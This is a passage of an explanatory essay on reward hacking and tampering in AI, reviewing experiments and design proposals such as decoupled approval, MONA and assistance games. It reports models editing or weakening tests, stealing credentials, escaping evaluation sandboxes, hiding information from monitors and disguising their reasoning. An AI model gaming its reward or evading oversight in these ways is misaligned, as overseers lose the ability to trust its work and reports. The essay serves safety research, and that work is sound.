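The models could produce this result without planning it. Whenever one happened to give itself a higher grade, training made high grades more likely. The reward no longer depended on the quality of the summaries, so writing worse ones did not reduce it. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, which shows that a system can take control of its reward and still do its task.

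The experiment is good evidence that training will lead a system to exploit any control it has over its reward. It can't show whether a system would seek that control, because the researchers gave it to the system. Africa and Ting also warn that removing that control might not be enough with a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence whether its developers release it.

### From flattery to reward tampering

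Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, gave an early demonstration that language models can alter their own reward without being specifically trained to. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then put the models in a new setting where the models could rewrite the code that calculated their reward, and some of them did.

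According to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the models rewrote their reward in less than 1% of attempts. But retraining them not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies that bear on whether people could lose control of AI. Two of them, this one and a study of reasoning models by Bondarenko and colleagues, concerned reward hacking. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence as "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and not how likely the danger is. They noted that the series of tasks in this study was artificial, that ordinary training might never produce anything like it, and that the rate of tampering was low. They also questioned whether the prompts in the study by Bondarenko and colleagues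 had encouraged the models to cheat. They chose the 19 studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

Those criticisms of the two studies are fair, but the review covers only models released up to mid-2025. Later work helps show how much each criticism matters.

The low rate is the least reassuring of them. If a finished model tampers in one attempt in a thousand, most of its users will never see it. But if the model is still in training and tampering earns more reward, the rate will grow. By the selection equation given earlier, a low starting rate only delays this growth.

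Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that a model cheated more often after reinforcement learning. They asked Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to combine a list of numbers to reach a target. The model had to return both its solution and the test that would check it, and it got full reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by changing the test. After a preliminary stage of training, it cheated in 4.7% of attempts. After reinforcement learning without any safeguard, in most attempts it replaced the test with one that always passed.

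### What else do models learn when cheating pays?

A model rewarded for cheating may also learn other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, models that learned to reward-hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored them and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained them to do so.

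A later Anthropic experiment is more relevant to the complaint about artificial tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments they knew were hackable, all from Anthropic's real training work. Hacker-Opus appears to be the model mentioned earlier that behaved well unless it thought somebody was grading it.

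Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In one simulation, based on a real incident at OpenAI, it stole credentials, attacked other systems to look for the answers and tried to take over the grader. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Its written reasoning in these cases showed a strong wish to please the grader or score highly. The researchers' starting model never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

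The environments were real, but the researchers had selected the hackable ones. They consider the result a plausible picture of a training run whose developer had not seriously tried to prevent reward hacking. It is therefore better evidence of what happens without precautions than of how Anthropic's released models behave. It fits the evidence from Højmark and colleagues that models trained to reward-hack give more weight to what graders want.

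Hacker-Opus was still very different from the machine in the original argument. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task it was working on. They also found no sabotage of research, which had occurred in the 2025 experiment, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

### What reduced the cheating?

In the 2025 experiment, training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Developers who see such a model behave well in conversation may wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

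Penalties can have a similar effect. Ward and colleagues added a monitor that could recognise only one kind of cheating, a test that always passed. When they penalised the model for this, it stopped using such tests. Instead, in about 26% of attempts, it removed one of the rules that the test was supposed to check. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

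A more successful remedy in the 2025 experiment was inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. If the instructions forbid editing the tests, and the model edits them anyway and gets full marks, training reinforces disobedience as well as editing. When the instructions allow the edit, the model gets the same reward without disobeying. Developers remove the permission after training. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that it has gaps. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, it reduced cheating without eliminating it.

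Their own method did better. They gave the model two extra sets of parameters. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training changed only one set, which they deleted at the end. Every kind of cheating fell almost to zero, including the kinds the monitor could not detect. On problems where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before. The monitor never affected the reward, so evading it did not raise the model's reward. The method has not yet been shown to work in reinforcement learning on models much larger than this one.

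### How common is interference with scoring now?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives early evidence that models cheat even when researchers haven't set out to make them. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, found that recent models from several developers raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, among other methods.

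Telling the models to stop did little to reduce reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a comparison in which METR varied the instructions for a task. The rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and when the model was asked not to cheat. It fell to 70% when the model was asked not to reward-hack, and rose to 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

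Strictly speaking, a model that changes its score in a test has not altered its reward, because the score is not used to update its parameters as it would be in training. Rogero quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models in training, from a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues. One model considered making a verification step always return "true".

Most of the cheating that evaluators described in 2026 did not alter the scoring process. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In METR's examples, the model revealed a hidden set of tests and extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, but it did not change how its work was scored.

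This kind of cheating can still make a test useless. METR measures a model by the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. Sol's figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

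Other recent figures vary enormously, partly because they count different things:

| Model and setting | What counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a programming test | Attempts to reward-hack, including theft of the grading criteria | About 80% of attempts | Rogero, from METR |
| Claude Opus 4.8, programming test | Finding a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of successes | Rogero, from the company Cursor |
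| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible programming problems | Reward hacking | 37.5%, or 20% with an instruction against it | *Reward Hacking*, notes on Anthropic's system card |
| Coding agents in real use | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening review | Nearly 2% of transcripts | Rogero, from the organisation Transluce |

As expected from the formal models, the high rates come from hard or impossible tasks, where honest work gets little or no reward, so they don't apply to everyday work. The rate in real use is much lower, but a severe case in about every fifty sessions is not rare for a product that many programmers use all day. Some of these cases come close to interference with scoring, because a user who reviews an agent's code is in effect its grader.

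None of the rates in the table measures tampering with the scoring process alone. Such tampering clearly happens. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview lists deleting failing tests among the model's faults, though as a case of overeager behaviour. But the evidence does not support a precise figure for how often tampering happens in ordinary training or use.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of hacking skill in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a permitted area. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, although none was prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. On one task, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to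 get into the institute's evaluation systems. It failed, but a model that got in might be able to change its score as well as find the answer.

In a more serious case, according to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system. Soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

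Of these cases, this one looks most like a system defending an advantage that people are trying to take away, but the models need not have been defending anything. If cheating still earned reward after the repairs, a model pursuing only its current task would look for a new way to cheat, and training would reinforce whatever it found. Rogero's account contains no evidence that the models used their control to rewrite their own rewards.

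### Is the problem getting better or worse?

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. Rogero cites two studies in which cheating generally rose with capability, with one developer's models as an exception in each. Rogero also cites a third study, in which cheating fell as capability rose.

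Some newer models do much better on particular tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted limits when a task is very hard or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anthropic wrote, in an assessment of unauthorised attacks by its own models during tests, that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

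A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding their cheating. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Rogero points out that using a monitor of that reasoning to set rewards can teach a model to disguise its thoughts while it keeps cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

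## Can the incentive to seize the signal be removed by design?

A developer can guard the reward equipment with passwords and encryption, or penalise a system whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Both become harder as systems become more capable. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most defences, and some models penalised for cheating have already learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Researchers have therefore looked for designs under which an agent would gain nothing by seizing the signal, even if it could do so easily.

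### Judging the future by today's goal

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that calculated their reward. His solution was to have the program judge every possible future with the reward function it has now. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent judges each future moment by whatever reward function will be in place by then. Leaving out discounting, the two sums are

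ordinary agent: R(s₁; F₁) + R(s₂; F₂) + R(s₃; F₃) + …

current-reward-function agent: R(s₁; F₀) + R(s₂; F₀) + R(s₃; F₀) + …

Here s₁ is the state of the world one step from now, F₁ is the reward function at that step, and F₀ is today's reward function. If the household robot edits its software to report 1,000 smiles a minute, the first sum becomes enormous, but the second does not increase, because today's software would detect no extra smiles in the house.

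Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares are switches that let the agent itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

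| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| Judges by today's function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Judges by today's function and ignores later changes to it | Leaves the switches alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent may have a reason to influence anything on a chain of arrows between its action and its reward. For the ordinary agent, one arrow runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, and a second runs from that function to tomorrow's reward, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with the function. Having the agent judge the future by today's function removes the second arrow and breaks the chain.

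But a longer chain remains. Today's action affects tomorrow's reward function, which affects what the agent does tomorrow, and so affects the world that today's function evaluates. An agent that values rocks today and foresees that the user will make it collect diamonds tomorrow has a reason to avoid the user. The agent in the last row breaks this chain too, because it plans as if it would go on valuing rocks whatever happened. It won't resist correction, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether accepting correction or preventing accidents matters more.

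A diagram of this kind can show that an incentive is absent, but only if it leaves out no real causal effect. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

The design also leaves the robot a reason to hold a photograph of a smile up to its camera, because it judges the future by today's smile-counting software, which would count the smile in the photograph. Hibbard addressed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* by defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The robot would then judge the future by what it believes about the residents, and a photograph it had put up itself wouldn't change those beliefs.

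His first example is a tiny environment in which the agent scores a point whenever its guess matches a hidden variable. The agent can overwrite what it sees, as with the delusion box, but this would make its guesses worse. The environment follows a pattern but departs from it at random on 1% of steps. After 69 steps without looking, there is an even chance that the agent has missed at least one departure. The agent therefore keeps looking, but in a perfectly predictable environment it would gain nothing by doing so once it had learned the pattern.

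Hibbard gave two such examples and no general proof. He also pointed out that designers have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues add that the match may not last. One model might represent 90% confidence that a room is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number would then favour dirty rooms. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to resist retraining.

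A robot that knows exactly how many people are smiling, and wants more of them to smile, may still drug people's coffee to make them smile. Hibbard later extended the principle to people. In his design, an agent rates possible futures by asking simulated people to score them between 0 and 1. It simulates people as they are today and gives them a simulated tour of each future, because if it asked people as they would be in that future, it could raise the scores by altering them. Today's people would not give a high score to a future in which people are rewired to be happy in jars, even though the rewired people would.

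A system must be powerful to simulate people this well, and it might be dangerous before it had learned what they value. Hibbard's solution was to divide the work. A first system observes people and builds the model but never acts. It learns from conversations held by separate agents, each of which talks to only one person. A second system then uses the finished model to act.

The tour is a weak point because today's people would see only a short stretch of each future, through images the agent supplies. An agent that searched a vast number of futures for the highest score might well choose one that looks much better on the tour than it is. Hibbard also wanted the agent's goal to become more accurate as its model improved, but saw that the agent might calculate that it should prevent such updates, much as the rock-collecting agent avoids the user.

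*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that giving an agent a correct goal would not remove this problem. It considers an agent that aims at human welfare and is certain of both its goal and its competence. The agent would not kill people, but it would still see the overseers who can stop it as a risk to its plans. It could lower that risk by gaining influence over them, and the harm to them would count for little because they are a tiny part of the population whose welfare it counts. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, that harm outweighs the gain only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would gain. To deter an agent from a 1% gain, a world of 8 billion people would need 80 million overseers.

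### Treating reward as evidence

Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure what its goal should be, because such an agent can learn something from being stopped. Several designs rely on this uncertainty. In these designs, the agent's goal is whatever people want, but it doesn't know what that is, and it treats smiles, ratings and button presses as evidence of it.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter found that treating reward as evidence of value is not enough to remove the incentive. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, they describe an agent that uses its rewards to work out how valuable each state of the world is, and then tries to reach valuable states. Suppose the agent knows that its sensor will read 1 after it jams the sensor, and that it will take this reading as evidence that the new state is worth 1. It then has a reason to jam the sensor. Everitt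 and Hutter prove that this agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

One proposed remedy is to have the agent predict, before it acts, both what its sensor will read and what an undisturbed judge would report, given the agent's current beliefs about what people value. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree. Suppose a chess-playing agent is looking at an unfamiliar position and thinks that a win (1), a loss (−1) and neither (0) are equally likely. It then predicts that an undisturbed judge would report 1 with a probability of a third. If the agent jams its sensor so that it always reads 1, the predictions disagree, so the rule forbids the action. The rule would forbid drugging the judge for the same reason, and the designers don't have to list the ways an agent might cheat.

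The agent can still learn from its rewards, which Everitt and Hutter compare to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the door shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any milk, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The analysis covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent also needs initial beliefs about what people value, and these must agree with its predictions of reward wherever nobody has interfered with the reward signal. How to specify such beliefs reliably remains an open question.

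Assistance games go further by removing the reward signal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game for a human and a robot. Both players get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either behavior being programmed in. Such a robot values a smile only as evidence of what people want, and drugging people would deprive it of useful information.

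That holds only if the robot interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose it thinks the residents are equally likely to want a cooked dinner or a quiet evening. It isn't a good cook, so dinner is worth 0.5 if they want it, while a quiet evening is worth 1 if they want that. The wrong choice is worth 0. If the robot asks them and does what they say, it can expect 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. It could also nag them until they say they want quiet, and then leave them alone. If it recognizes that the nagging caused their answer, it expects only 0.5 from this plan. If it would treat the answer as their real preference, it expects 1, so it chooses nagging over asking.

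The robot therefore needs a good model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The designers have to supply this model, because the robot never observes what people want and so can't learn by checking its guesses. Everitt and colleagues note that a common choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals. This is a poor description of someone the robot has drugged or pressured. A wrong model can also lead the robot to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with the right model, the robot might interrogate people by force to get more information.

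Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that needs no such model. The agent predicts what reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless routine, and pursues that function. Nagging people to change the reward function doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't affect what they would have chosen under the routine. But the agent might ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the routine.

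Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how easily a wrong model of people can make a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns to build a shape from blocks. The person wants either an L or one other shape, and the robot doesn't know which. After two blocks, the person can put the third on top or at the side. Either move suits the L, but only the side suits the other shape. The robot assumes that the person pays no attention to it and picks at random among the suitable moves. If b is its initial probability for the other shape, then a block at the side raises this to

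2b / (1 + b).

With b = 20%, the result is 33%, so the robot still assigns the L a higher probability and finishes an L. A block on top would also lead to an L. Whenever b is below a third, no move by the person will make the robot build the other shape.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted an L would put the block on top, where the robot couldn't misunderstand it, so a block at the side must mean the other shape, whatever the robot believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works after a single move in a certain class of games, and confirm it in simulations of the block task. Other researchers worry that such a robot would misunderstand people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would at least respond more readily to what people do.

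Assistance games are also hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. This let them solve larger problems, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the general method too slow for a robot to use while it works.

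### Asking about one action and taking another

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose at each step the action that their overseer would rate most highly. The overseer considers an action's long-term consequences when rating it, and the agent doesn't add up future ratings. Such an agent has no reason to prepare to control later ratings, but it may still prefer an action that corrupts its own rating.

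*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also tries to remove this incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. The learning algorithm then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating, and does not update on the action the agent carried out.

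Suppose a robot tidies up half the time and presses a button the other half. The overseer rates tidying at 1 and pressing the button at 0, but each press adds 10 to the rating the equipment records for that step.

| Action | Average rating if the robot asks about what it does | Average rating under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy up | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

Under decoupled approval, the robot is pressing the button half the time, whichever action it asks about. Both ratings therefore rise by 5 on average, and tidying keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the average update is the same as if tampering were impossible.

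*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world for testing the method. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change the feedback it learns from by pushing or throwing a block. The blocks are meant to stand for any feedback a system can influence, including a person's. One of the paper's examples is a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

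In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could open a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
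| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so about 6% is probably the rate of accidental tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which went unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

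The results are good, but the overseer was a program that had learned to play the game from the true rewards, so its ratings were accurate and it never got tired. A human overseer would have to rate actions that nobody had taken, which is harder than judging a result.

The proof also assumes that tampering changes all ratings equally. That is reasonable for a button that adds 10 to a counter, but persuasion tends to raise the ratings of particular actions. Suppose the robot can flatter a resident, and flattery adds 10 only to the resident's rating of flattery. An uninfluenced resident rates flattery at 0 and tidying at 1. If the robot flatters with probability p, the average rating of flattery is 10p, which is higher than the rating of tidying once p is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They suspect that decoupled approval could still work if the agent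 takes these actions rarely enough, but they haven't proved it. The method is therefore more convincing as protection against reward tampering than against manipulation of the human.

### Planning no further than people can follow

Most of the improvement in the apple game came before decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their latest action threw about any blocks they came across, but didn't seek them out. They had no reason to set up later opportunities, because nothing after the current step counted.

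Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied this idea to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system is trained to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

Training doesn't count later rewards when it scores a step. The system can still learn useful tasks that take many steps, but only if the overseer can see at each step why it is worth taking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a system has no incentive to control its later rewards, unlike one trained in the ordinary way.

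They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same feedback:

- **Programming:** a language model wrote tests from a description of a task, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and its programs did badly on a proper set of tests. With MONA it earned less reward but wrote better programs.
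- **Loans:** a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't notice. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
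- **Camera:** an agent got a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The game ended when a camera saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both.

In the camera game, honest work earns 0.9 if it takes 10 steps, and the trick earns 1.7 if it takes 30. An agent that maximizes its total reward will therefore choose the trick. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera carries a penalty of 0.01, and an overseer who sees no use in the move won't offset that penalty.

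The loan experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to hide information from a monitor, but the monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the original model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The hidden code came back, because summaries that secretly encoded the nationality led to better decisions. Asking experts to forecast the outcome could cause the same problem, because they might notice the hidden nationality and predict a good result without saying why.

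MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a model can flatter someone in one reply. A system trained with MONA also has a reason to mislead the overseer about how useful its current action will be. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for people to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a superhuman system.

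MONA also limits long-term planning. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a mistake to expert players, so they would not have approved it, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they think those systems can still do only limited harm. Developers can also choose an intermediate planning horizon. In the camera game, agents that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's estimates were poor, agents needed to do some planning of their own to complete the task at all.

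A pessimistic agent can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it limits itself to plans that look good even if it is wrong about the world. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that considers its hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

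In the example of the box and the camera, the agent began 90% sure that its reward depended on the box. One accidental misreading would lower this to about 8%. An agent with β = 95% would still include the box in its calculations, so it would keep working honestly. A second misreading would lower the probability to under 0.1%, and this agent would then drop the box from its calculations and hold up the paper. An agent with β = 99.95% would stay honest even then.

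Cohen and Hutter's full agent considers far more than two hypotheses. They prove that, for any kind of event below a chosen level of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause it. This covers catastrophes that nobody has thought to describe, and presumably a takeover of the reward signal too. In the long run, the agent also does at least about as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. But it can still cause kinds of events that the mentor has caused before, including disasters, and it would avoid unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. Its calculations are also impossible to carry out in general, so anyone building it would have to approximate them.

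### Which designs need an exact goal?

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an objective gives an agent a reason to tamper. They don't address whether training on that objective produces an agent that pursues it. Model-based utility, value reinforcement learning, assistance games and pessimistic agents are each defined by a formula for what the agent maximises, and the proofs about them assume that the agent follows this formula exactly.

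Nobody knows how to install a formula like that in a trained neural network. Developers could reward a language model for behaving like the robot in an assistance game, asking questions and accepting corrections. But the model might learn to value a good rating from whoever checks this behaviour, which would bring back the reward signal that the design was supposed to remove.

Decoupled approval and MONA are more practical today because they only change which behaviour training reinforces, and developers can apply them to ordinary networks. However, their guarantees are weaker. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might have goals of its own and follow a long plan to cheat, even though training never rewarded it. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that had no incentive to tamper in training might still tamper in new situations.

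The designs have different gaps, and developers can combine many of them. For instance, Farquhar and colleagues recommend using MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps.

| Design | Misreading the signal | Working on the human | Reward tampering | Needs an exact goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | Not prevented, but one version accepts correction | Not prevented | Prevents edits to the reward program, but not faked inputs | Yes |
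| Model-based utility, judged by people as they are today | Depends on finding the right thing in the model | Removes the gain from altering people, but not from misleading previews | Removes the gain from faked inputs | Yes |
| Value reinforcement learning with the agreement rule | Depends on the initial beliefs | Prevented if those beliefs are right | Prevented if those beliefs are right | Yes |
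| Assistance games | Depends on the model of the human | Prevented if that model is right | Prevented if that model is right | Yes |
| Decoupled approval | Not prevented | Not prevented when influence favours particular actions | Prevented when tampering raises all ratings equally | No |
| MONA | Not prevented | Removes the incentive for plans of several steps, but not for single steps | Removes the incentive for plans of several steps, but not for single steps | No |
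| Pessimistic agents | Limited while the right reading stays plausible | Unlikely if unprecedented | Unlikely if unprecedented | Yes |

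## Would rewarding AI with measures of human well-being avoid the problem?

Most of those designs change how an agent uses its reward. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would change what the reward measures. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect the next generation of AI to learn mostly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects on the world, including people's health, comfort and satisfaction. Their proposal is the most prominent current version of the idea that Hibbard proposed in 2001 and later gave up.

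### Why not let people judge?

In RLHF, people usually decide whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. For example, an expert might approve a fitness plan without finding out whether it made anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because a system can't learn better strategies that its raters fail to recognise, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

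Their example of a system that got past the ceiling is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

A grounded reward, in their terms, comes from what happens after the system acts. A health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor's on exam results, and a climate agent's on measurements of carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting how bad a headache is or whether a cake was tasty, as long as they eat the cake before rating the recipe.

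Rewarding AI with measures of human well-being would remove some of the easiest ways to win approval for bad work. The chatbot that lied about bookings got thumbs-ups because the simulated users rated it before they reached the airport. If they had rated it after the trip, the lie would not have earned a thumbs-up.

But prejudgement is also a safeguard. Someone who has to approve each step in advance can reject one that makes no sense, and MONA relies on this. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes writes that the DeepMind researchers behind MONA see effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as the goal. Byrnes thinks both are right. He agrees that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals of its own, though he wishes it didn't. Requiring approval in advance stops a health assistant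 from discovering a better training plan, but also from discovering that a sedative would raise its user's sleep score.

### A fitness assistant with two levels of reward

Silver and Sutton accept that people could not steer an AI that had a single fixed signal, and they sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network combines several grounded signals into one number, which the agent learns to increase. If the user asks it to "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the signals to raise their satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning.

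Suppose the network scores each signal from 0 to 1 and begins by averaging them. After a while the user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes the weights to 0.4 for heart rate, 0.5 for sleep and 0.1 for steps. With some invented scores, four plans would earn the following:

| What the assistant does | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward before the complaint | Reward after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
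| Coaches the user sensibly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nags the user to walk until midnight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Adds false steps to the tracker's log | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Slips sedatives into the user's tea | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The correction stops the nagging, which now scores lower than sensible coaching. It doesn't stop the assistant from falsifying the log, because the user doesn't know about it. It also makes sedation the highest-scoring plan, because the user's exhaustion led the network to put more weight on sleep.

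Byrnes gives wilder examples. The assistant might force its user to exercise forever on pain of death, or take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish might make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then bribe whoever runs the exam. Every signal in the scheme offers openings of both kinds:

| Signal | Working on the user | Reward tampering |
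|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | A drug that slows the heart | Changing the stored readings |
| Sleep | Sedatives | Changing the rule for what counts as sleep |
| Steps | Threats that keep the user walking | The paint shaker |
| Satisfaction | Flattery, pressure or drugs | Entering ratings in the user's name |
| Combined reward | Persuading the user to value whatever is easiest to fake | Editing the network's output |

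The last two rows exist only because of the upper level. An assistant that controls the step log earns 0.64 with the new weights, but would earn 1 if the network counted only steps. It therefore has a reason to convince its user that steps are what matter.

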